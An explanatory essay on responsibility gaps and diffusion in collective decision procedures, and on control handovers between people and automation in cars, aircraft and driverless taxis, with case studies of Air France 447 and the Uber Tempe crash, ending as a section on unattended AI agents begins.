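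An agent can secure an outcome from a given point if she has a strategy that produces it whatever the others do. We find these points by working backwards from the ends of the procedure. At a decision point, an agent can secure the outcome if she has an action that, however the others act, leads to a point from which she can still secure it.

An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the actual course of events, she had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it. The idea comes from a principle stated by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that moral responsibility requires the ability to act differently. Frankfurt also constructed cases in which the principle seems to fail, similar to that of a learner driver who turns left when her instructor would have turned left anyway.

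A mechanism is gap-free if every end point has at least one counterfactually responsible agent. The missile procedure is not gap-free. If the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch. But if an enemy attacks and the President does not order a response, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys. Nobody is responsible either if the President gives the order and an officer refuses.

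### Why a gap-free procedure needs someone who could have gone either way

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a point if, from there, she can guarantee either outcome, Yes or No. A mechanism is an elected dictatorship if every path from start to end passes through a point that has a dictator, though different paths may have different dictators. They prove that when everyone knows what has happened at earlier points, a mechanism is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

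One half of the proof is short. If a path has a dictator on it, she could have secured the opposite of whatever happened, so she is responsible. The other half shows that a gap-free mechanism cannot contain a path without a dictator:

1. Suppose that it does contain one. Somebody is responsible at the end of this path, so at some point along it somebody can secure an outcome. Take the earliest such point, and suppose that agent A can secure No there.
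2. A is not a dictator, so A cannot secure Yes there.
3. Events could therefore continue in such a way that A keeps No secure and never becomes able to secure Yes. They end in No.
4. Nobody else can secure Yes during this stretch, because two agents cannot guarantee opposite outcomes from the same point.
5. So anyone responsible for the No must have been able to secure Yes before A's point. But nobody could secure anything before that point, so nobody is responsible, and the mechanism has a gap after all.

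Having a dictator on only some paths of a decision procedure does not ensure that someone is responsible for every outcome. In a Senate with just two members, the Vice President breaks ties and so is a dictator whenever the senators disagree, but nobody is responsible for the result when they agree.

A dictator does not have to use her power. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by secret majority vote. No committee member can settle the result alone, so none is ever responsible. The dean is always responsible, because she could have secured either answer before she passed the question on. A manager is in the same position when she lets software decide a case that she had full power to decide herself.

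The theorem holds only for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that one supervisor of a vehicle rules out one of three options (stop, slow down or carry on) and a colleague then chooses between the other two. The supervisor could have ruled out whichever option is chosen, so there is no gap. Yet neither of them can ever choose freely among all three options.

### What changes when agents lack information

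In 2017, officials in Northumberland, England, settled a tied council election by drawing straws. Naumov and Tao model a draw in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. If Bob loses, he is responsible under the definition above, because he could have won by picking the other straw. This is absurd, since he cannot tell which straw wins. Naumov and Tao therefore add the condition that an agent is responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome.

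With this requirement, gap-free mechanisms and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. A mechanism is still gap-free if every path contains someone who knows how to secure either outcome, but some mechanisms are gap-free without such a person on every path. Every gap-free mechanism does need a weaker kind of dictator on each path, who knows how to secure one outcome and has a strategy for the other, but may not know which strategy it is.

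Even this weaker condition does not rule out a gap. Suppose Bob may also concede. He then knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win, so he is a dictator of the weaker kind. But if he loses, nobody is responsible, because nobody knew how to make him win. A remote supervisor whose video feed has frozen could be in a similar position. One of her two options, braking or driving on, will avoid a collision, but she does not know which.

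### Two supervisors and a shuttle

In one hypothetical case, a driverless shuttle detects something in the road that may be a person or a plastic bag. It sends a picture to two remote supervisors, Maya and Tom. Each presses "stop" or does nothing, at the same moment and without knowing the other's choice. Under the operating company's first rule, the shuttle stops only if both press "stop".

| Both must press | Tom presses | Tom does nothing |
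|---|---|---|
| Maya presses | Stops | Drives on |
| Maya does nothing | Drives on | Drives on |

If the object is a person and the shuttle drives on, nobody is counterfactually responsible. Neither Maya nor Tom could have guaranteed a stop, because the other might have done nothing. If the shuttle stops for a plastic bag, both are responsible, since either could have kept it moving by doing nothing.

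The company then changes the rule so that either supervisor can stop the shuttle alone.

| Either can stop it | Tom presses | Tom does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Maya presses | Stops | Stops |
| Maya does nothing | Stops | Drives on |

Now both are responsible if the shuttle hits someone, and nobody is responsible for a needless stop. If the company dismisses Tom and lets Maya decide alone, she is responsible for both kinds of mistake.

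| Rule | Shuttle fails to stop for a person | Shuttle stops for a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Both must press | Nobody responsible | Both responsible |
| Either can stop it | Both responsible | Nobody responsible |
| Maya decides alone | Maya responsible | Maya responsible |

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) warns that it can lead to a circle of blame after the event, or to a bystander effect in which each party leaves the problem to the others.

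The bystander effect can cancel the benefit of letting either supervisor stop the shuttle. Suppose Maya and Tom each miss 10% of hazards, independently of each other. If either can stop the shuttle, the pair misses only 1%, whereas if both must press, it misses 19%. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and now misses a third of hazards, the pair misses about 11% under the rule that either can stop it, slightly more than the 10% Maya would miss alone. Experiments on teams of AI agents have looked for a similar effect.

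Naumov and Tao show that diffusion is hard to avoid in procedures where agents act in turn and know everything that has happened. Any such procedure that never produces diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and if it has only two agents, one is a dictator from the start. Together with their theorem about gaps, this means that a yes-or-no procedure of this kind without diffusion also has no responsibility gaps.

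The converse is false, as the American President's power to veto bills shows. Congress can kill a bill, or pass it and override any veto, so it is a dictator from the start and there is no gap. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

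### Taking turns

Suppose a stop needs both supervisors to press, but Tom now sees what Maya has done before he chooses. If Maya presses and Tom does nothing, Tom is responsible for the failure to stop, because he could have completed the stop. If Maya does nothing, there is still a responsibility gap, because she could not have guaranteed that Tom would press, and Tom can no longer complete the stop when his turn comes.

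The order in which people act can change who is responsible for the outcome. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles, which must field a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If the three choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a mismatch. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible for a mismatch.

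In Jiang and Naumov's clemency example, no order of decisions ensures that someone is responsible. In many American states, a board and the governor must both support a prisoner's petition for clemency. Normally the board decides first. If it refuses and the state executes an innocent prisoner, nobody is counterfactually responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support and the governor could not overrule the board. The same problem arises, with the roles swapped, if the governor decides first.

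Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, proves that turn-taking procedures with two agents leave no gap, using Montana's clemency procedure as the main example. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the previous result because Shi also counts responsibility for seeing to it that an outcome occurs. An agent is responsible in this sense if she could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the choice that removed the last alternative. A board that refuses clemency meets all three conditions, as does Maya if she acts first and does nothing.

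Shi's proof relies on the fact that, at any point in a finite game where two players take turns, either one player can secure a given result or the other can prevent it. If a result was not inevitable, one agent made the choice that removed the last alternative to it. If she could secure the result throughout, she is responsible for seeing to it. If at some point she could not, the other agent could have prevented the result from that point, and so is counterfactually responsible.

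The argument fails for three agents, and Shi's example comes from a real case. In 1984 a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years for murder. By 2014 many people doubted the evidence. The Governor supported clemency but the Board intended to refuse it, so legislators introduced a bill to let the Governor decide alone.

Suppose the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then refused clemency. Nobody would have been responsible for Beach's continued imprisonment in either sense. The Legislature could not have guaranteed his release, since the Governor might have changed his mind. The Board could not have guaranteed from the start that Beach would stay in prison, since the Legislature might have taken away its power. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

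### Responsibility for the gap itself

Even if nobody would have been responsible for Beach's imprisonment, the Legislature would have been responsible for the fact that nobody was, because it could have passed the bill and so ensured that the Governor was responsible for whatever happened. This kind of responsibility is called second-order responsibility.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an everyday example. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigns the paper to anyone, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for the gap. If the chair falls ill and nobody replaces her, there may also be a second-order gap, and we can ask who is responsible for that.

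Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in a known sequence, and could together have avoided the harm, then someone is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. With two supervisors, someone is therefore responsible at the first or second order. If Maya acts first and does nothing, she is second-order responsible for the failure to stop, because pressing would have made Tom responsible for any failure.

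One advantage of this approach is that it can identify an individual where group responsibility would identify only a group. Suppose three factories, A, B and C, act in that order, and each has enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river. A holds back, but B and then C dump theirs. B and C together could have saved the fish, so a standard account of group responsibility blames the pair. On Jiang and Naumov's account, only B is second-order responsible, because if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths.

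A higher order of responsibility does not imply less blame. If A dumps its waste first, the fish die whatever B and C do. A is only third-order responsible, because it could not have guaranteed that B and C would both refrain from dumping. But by ordinary standards A killed the fish, and on Shi's definition A saw to it that they died.

### Checking a procedure and designing a better one

A company might want to check its procedures for responsibility gaps and diffusion before anyone gets hurt. A small table is enough for two supervisors, but the check quickly becomes impractical for large systems because the number of possible endings doubles with each additional agent who makes a yes-or-no choice. With thirty such agents, there are more than a billion.

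Jiang and Naumov prove that no fast method can check every decision procedure for gaps or diffusion from a compact description of its rules, unless fast methods also exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Checking for gaps is harder than checking for diffusion, but surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither is only as hard as checking for diffusion. In their paper on higher-order responsibility, they show that checking whether responsibility up to a given order closes every gap becomes harder as the order rises.

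Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, move from checking mechanisms to designing them, and treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. A mechanism has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. If either supervisor can stop the shuttle, it hits someone only when both Maya and Tom miss a chance to prevent it. This rule therefore gives two-oversight of collisions, and one careless or malicious supervisor cannot cause a collision alone.

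In the main example, six factories take turns discharging waste into three lakes. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four use it. If one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, each can save all the fish by spreading its own waste across the three lakes, so fish die only if both agents fail to do so.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. To find one, they calculate, for each decision point, the smallest number of avoidable wrong choices that would make harm inevitable. One agent takes every point where that number is one, another takes every point where it is two, and so on. A single choice can reduce the number by at most one, so harm can occur only if every agent makes a mistake. The method is fast relative to the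 size of the procedure's full diagram, but that diagram may be enormous.

### Does responsibility require a guarantee?

Counterfactual responsibility requires a strategy that is certain to work, and such a strategy rarely exists for real machines. If the network loses one stop command in a thousand, Maya cannot guarantee a stop. Under this definition, nobody would be responsible for a collision, even if she saw the person and chose not to send the command.

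Certainty also causes problems in votes. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who all vote, by secret ballot, to kill a cat. None of them could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death, so nobody is responsible in either of Shi's senses. Most people would still hold all three responsible.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, avoid this result with a weaker test. A person is responsible for an outcome if she is a minimally autonomous agent, her conduct causally contributed to the outcome, and she could have acted in a way that was less likely to contribute to it. Each of the three voters could have voted to spare the cat, so each is responsible. The test also works well for the shuttle, which either supervisor can stop. If only Maya presses and the stop is needless, she is responsible for it, whereas on the stricter definition nobody is.

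Some gaps remain, which Braham and van Hees call responsibility voids. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. They go to different ones. Neither could have made a missed meeting less likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for it.

Philosophers disagree about how common such voids are. *The Problem of No Hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2022) identifies one example as central to the dispute. In it, three engineers vote on whether a shuttle's brakes, sensors and software are each safe. Each engineer thinks a different one of the three is unsafe. Every component passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves the shuttle although all its members consider it unsafe.

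The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that nobody can be held responsible in a case like this. On Braham and van Hees's test, each engineer could have made approval less likely by voting against every component, but that would have meant voting against two that she believed to be safe. Braham and van Hees assume for simplicity that every available alternative is reasonable. The dispute over the engineers depends largely on whether voting against every component was a reasonable alternative.

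Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of procedures without a dictator, voids can be ruled out only if responsibility can be fragmented, meaning that people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They imagine a hiring committee with three candidates, of whom Ben and Alice are social choice theorists and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied and the chair chooses Ben. Alice's supporter helped to bring about the choice of a social choice theorist and is responsible for that, while Charlie's supporter is responsible for the choice of a man. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

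Other researchers treat responsibility as a matter of degree. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides it using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able to stop bears more responsibility than an agent with a 0.4 chance. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) measures how far a group restricts what someone else can do, even when no member does so alone. Using the Shapley value to divide the group's effect among its *k* members requires considering 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, which soon takes a lot of computation.

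### When the sole decider is a machine

None of these definitions of responsibility is sufficient for blame. Jiang and Naumov describe an accident in which one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry could not have stopped in time, so only the uncle could have guaranteed that there was no collision, and he alone is counterfactually responsible. But he was trying to obey the law, and we could not blame him unless he had an obligation to drive on.

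The trees also leave out the time a person needs to get ready to act. The woman in the motorway car can take the wheel at any time while she watches her film, so in a simple tree she has a strategy for avoiding a crash. She may not have seen the danger, so it helps to require that she also know how to avoid the crash. But a tree with fixed turns still does not represent the seconds she needs to look up and understand the road.

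A larger omission is that the mathematics does not distinguish agents that can bear blame from those that cannot. Naumov and Tao explicitly set aside gaps that arise because an agent lacks moral agency, and Braham and van Hees assume that their agents have it. If the shuttle company replaces Maya with a program, the procedure remains gap-free and free of diffusion because the program alone is responsible for every outcome, even though no human is responsible for any of them. Mohsen and Naumov's six factories are also gap-free when a single AI agent controls them all.

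Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. We could represent this by starting the tree earlier. The shuttle's owner could have left it in the depot, which would have guaranteed that it hit nobody, so the owner is counterfactually responsible for any collision. The manufacturer could also have declined to build the shuttle, and the regulator could have refused to license it, so on the longer tree all three are responsible, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

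## Handovers between people and machines in cars and aircraft

A driver may have to take over a car several seconds before she is ready. This can leave an interval with no controller, when no human or machine has both the power and the readiness to steer the system. A transition demand, which is the car's request that the driver take over, does not create such an interval by itself, because the car keeps steering while she looks up from her film.

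A handover leaves nobody in control if the machine stops steering, or stops dealing with a hazard, before the person is ready to do so. Researchers use "time budget" for the time between the demand to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit, and "takeover time" for the time the person needs. If the time budget is seven seconds and the driver needs twelve, nobody is in control for five seconds, unless the car has a safe default state, such as a controlled stop.

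### How quickly people respond

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take back control of a simulated car when it prompted them. The drivers had been reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and nothing forced them to hurry. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading made their times longer and more varied. The researchers advised designers to consider this whole range, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

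Drivers took over much faster in experiments with more urgent situations. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 sets of results, mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
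|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device instead of not using one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert (five studies or fewer) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible warning instead of a purely visual one (five studies or fewer) | 1.41 seconds faster |

The time budget helps explain why the two sets of results differ so much. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so the driver who took 25.7 seconds might have taken over sooner in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. The low average is not reassuring either, because a driver in a hurry may brake before she knows what she is braking for, and an average does not show the slowest drivers, who are most likely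 to run out of time.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers measure takeover time in two ways. Some measure the time until the driver is physically ready, for example when her hands reach the wheel. Others measure the time until her first conscious input, usually when she turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex.

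Even after making a conscious input, a driver needs time to drive well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) reported results for 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. They did not lose control of the car for all that time, but a driver who has touched the wheel after three seconds still needs more time to steady the steering.

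Liang and colleagues therefore propose that a car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. The studies they reviewed recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. In a selection of these studies, the buffer averaged 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this measure, the ten seconds in the motorway example would suit an average driver but not a slow one. The 6-second average also depends on which time budgets the researchers tested. If the car demands a takeover very early, drivers may treat the demand as a false alarm.

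Much of this evidence comes from simulators. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. About two-thirds of the drivers who braked or steered began before the system disengaged, typically by only a fraction of a second.

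Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

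A driver can be braking while the danger still grows. Time to collision, which is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*, begins to rise only when the driver slows relative to the car in front at a rate greater than *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 40 metres closing at 10 metres per second, she has four seconds and must slow at more than 2.5 metres per second squared to gain any time. If she slows at 1 metre per second squared, the time to collision initially falls by 0.6 seconds every second.

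These results show that a car's record of when the driver took control is a poor guide to when the danger passed. Taking over did not necessarily make the situation worse, since drivers often intervene because a gap is already closing. The drivers also chose when to act and were supposed to be watching the road, advantages that a Level 3 driver absorbed in a film lacks.

*Highly automated driving* identifies a driver's working memory as the main factor in whether they take over without a collision, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which people may sleep at the wheel. The car raises the backrest, warns them for 30 seconds, and then stops if they do not take over.

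### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation makes it hard for people to stay ready to take over. Designers automate a task because people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate. Operators then have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. They need more skill than before to handle these rare and difficult cases, but they get less practice.

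Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg apply this to air traffic control in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*. A controller who takes over must understand both the traffic and what the automation has been doing with it, which may take longer than handling the traffic by hand from the start. They cite reviews from 2012 and 2018 that found many of the ironies of automation unresolved. The 2018 review also found that aviation had become safer as people learned to cope with them.

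Lost awareness is the most direct obstacle to a good takeover. The motorway driver may not know, for example, that a lorry has been drawing level for the past minute. However, more awareness does not always produce a better takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites an experiment in which drivers' awareness beforehand made no significant difference to the risk of collision, whereas mental stress made their performance worse.

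Telling people to keep watching does not reliably work. Bainbridge cited wartime research on radar watchkeeping to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, report that ship's officers who use automatic positioning systems describe their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

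This weakens the case for holding Level 2 drivers responsible, which assumes that drivers can stay ready to intervene by watching. Some people do manage this, but it can be tiring. One Tesla driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) said he was always a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel and found it exhausting. A duty to watch is reasonable only if manufacturers help drivers fulfil it.

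### Confusion, accidents and bad timing

Even an alert driver can be wrong about whether they or the car is in control. Human factors researchers call this mode confusion. It happens easily when the same action has different effects. In some of the cars that Wang and Zhou studied, pressing the accelerator temporarily overrides the automation, and in others it switches the automation off. A driver who moves from one car to another may believe that the car will resume steering or braking when it will not.

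In an extreme form of mode confusion, the operator does not know that a mode exists. Calvert and colleagues describe two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people in total. Faulty sensor readings activated a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand. Calvert and colleagues write that the pilots did not know it was installed, though Boeing told airlines about it after the first crash.

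Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Teslas. Some found handovers predictable. One said her car had only ever disengaged when it lacked the information it needed. Others took control by accident. One driver, who found watching exhausting, had to keep steady pressure on the wheel to show that he was there. If he flinched and gripped it, the car gave him the steering when, he said, he "didn't want it." For another, barely touching the brake pedal had the same effect.

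Several drivers said their cars handed back control when the road was hardest to deal with. Where roadworks had removed the lane markings, one woman's car would "just be like, nope, your turn". Another driver's car would do the same at a right-angled bend on a country road if its view round the corner was blocked. This is a clear example of Bainbridge's irony, because the conditions that automation cannot handle are often difficult for people too. The accounts come from sixteen volunteers, many of them recruited on social media, so they show how these handovers feel to drivers but cannot be used to estimate how often they happen.

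Sometimes the car does not issue a transition demand. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in October 2022 in which a car with Level 2 assistance moved onto a curved motorway exit without slowing down. The assistance then switched off without a warning, and the driver did not swerve until just before hitting the guardrail. Li and colleagues reproduced this crash and another on a test track with two models of car, and neither car ever issued a transition demand.

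Li and colleagues estimate, from cases where the cars gave a warning, that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. Only two drivers took part, and both knew what was coming, so an ordinary driver would probably need longer.

### Feeling in control

If people could tell when they were in control, they might correct some of these problems themselves. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a country road, and in each automated run it failed without alerting the driver and headed towards a motorcyclist. The driver could not control the speed, so she had to steer away.

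In one mode, shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, traded control, the driver took over completely by pushing against the wheel. If she relaxed for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back. Each driver completed four runs in each mode and then rated, among other things, whether she had enough control.

Drivers reacted more slowly under traded control and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist. This fits the idea that a person who is already steering has less to take over. George and colleagues had expected drivers who reacted quickly to rate their feeling of control higher, but slower drivers did. Complacency does not explain this well, because drivers under shared control both reacted faster and gave higher ratings. George and colleagues suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction,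 while a late one needs a large movement that feels more like control.

Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when it pushed against them less, although it was following a fixed path and had no understanding of them. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because their participants were few, young and mostly alike. Still, a driver's confidence seems to be weak evidence that a system is under meaningful human control, because a car may feel cooperative without responding to her reasons.

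### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain left to rest, and two co-pilots remained in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. Times in the table are measured from the disconnection.

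| Time | What happened | Ability | Authority | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The autopilot held the aircraft level at 35,000 feet. | The autopilot could fly it, and so could the co-pilots. | The autopilot flew; the co-pilots could override it. | The autopilot |
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnected. | The co-pilots could fly, but did not know what was wrong. | The co-pilots | Nobody, for about a second |
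| 1 second | The co-pilot on the right said that he had the controls. He soon pulled the nose up. | He had no training in flying by hand at this height without reliable speeds. | The co-pilot on the right | The co-pilot on the right |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning began to sound continuously. He kept pulling. | Lowering the nose could still have saved the aircraft, but neither man recognised the stall. | The co-pilot on the right | He moved the controls, but the aircraft did not do what he wanted. |
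| 92 seconds | His colleague took the controls. He took them back without saying so. | Neither understood the situation. | Each acted as if he had it. | It changed hands twice. |
| 98 seconds | The captain returned. | He had the most experience, but had missed what had happened. | The captain had the final say. | The co-pilot on the right |
| About 220 seconds | Both co-pilots moved their sticks at once. | Little height remained. | Unclear | The computers added the two inputs together. |
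| 263 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. | | | |

Nobody had hold of the controls for about a second, which did no harm. Somebody was at the controls throughout the next four minutes, but nobody understood enough to use them well, so checking only whether someone was at the controls would have missed what went wrong. Calvert and colleagues point out that people may be able to work a vehicle's controls in an emergency without having meaningful control. They call this ability "operational control", a looser use of the term than the one here.

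Mode confusion probably made matters worse. Without reliable airspeed readings, the flight computers had switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling. The BEA also found that the flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to point the nose, had disappeared and returned in a different mode. Its cues may have prompted the co-pilot to keep climbing.

The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, and it stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings recovered and the warning started again. A pilot who trusted the alarm could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

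### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

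The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system detected. In the table, the times count down to the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Ability | Authority | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classed her as a vehicle. | The system could detect her but not identify her. Vasquez could drive but was not looking. | The system drove; Vasquez could override it at any time. | The system |
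| 5.2 to 2.6 | It classed her as an unknown object, a vehicle and then a bicycle. | The same | The same | The system, which did not slow down for her |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her. | The same | The same | The system |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, and held back from braking for a second. | The car's brakes worked, and could have reduced the impact. | Uber did not let the system brake at once; Vasquez could. | Nobody was ready to brake. |
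| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow down. | Vasquez had looked up, too late to avoid the collision. | Both could slow the car. | The system |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel, which switched the system off. | She could steer, but had no time. | Vasquez | Vasquez |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car had what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a control gap long before that night.

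Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. It gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, when the system had detected the danger but was not allowed to brake, and the operator, who could have braked, had not noticed it.

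The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and said that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

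Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Some critics call her position a moral crumple zone, because the nearest human took the blame for a failure of the whole system. The charge had some basis, since she chose to have the programme on and so had indirect control over her inattention, but her employer had given one person a task at which people predictably fail.

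### Taking the driver out of the car

The 2018 review cited by Nylin and colleagues suggests that some of the ironies may have no solution as long as a person must step in when automation gives up. This invites a simple reply:

1. The interval arises because a machine that has been driving needs an unready person to take over.
2. A driverless car never needs this, because it can always bring itself to a safe stop.
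3. So removing the driver removes the interval.

The record of driverless taxis supports much of this reply. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The company has an interest in the result, but a service with these figures clearly does not have constant lapses of control.

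Waymo's service still involves people. When a car meets something it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who might tell it which lane is open. In a 2024 account, Waymo compares this to phoning a friend and stresses that the car remains in control and may reject the advice. The assistant therefore has some ability and a little authority, but no operational control. She does not need to be ready within seconds, because the car can wait for her.

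The second premise is weaker, because waiting is not always harmless. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. It said that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion. Unlike a single driver's slow response, a shortage of assistants can affect a whole fleet.

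Operating a vehicle remotely can also be harder than operating it from inside. Calvert and colleagues cite research that put the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at about 100 times that of piloted general aviation, mainly because of poorly designed controls. A remote pilot faces the same handover problem as a pilot in the cockpit, but with less information. Remote assistance avoids this problem only if the vehicle can manage on its own until a person responds.

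Besides steering, people on board deal with accidents. Calvert and colleagues describe a review of 100 shipping accidents, which concluded that autonomous ships would run aground less often but that fires and groundings would have worse consequences with no crew to respond. The lack of a person on board also mattered in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. It was designed to stop at the side of the road as a safe default, and it had no driver to look underneath first.

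## AI agents that run unattended

An AI agent running on a server can write code, send messages and open accounts within the same minute, often with nobody watching. A driverless taxi, by contrast, is in one place at a time and visible to people in the street. People usually use an agent so that they can give it a task and turn to other work, so it can go unwatched without a failed handover like those in cars and aircraft.

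Once an agent is running unattended, nobody has operational control of it, though the person who started it can usually still stop it. How much this matters depends on what the agent does during that time and whether anyone would notice a problem.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

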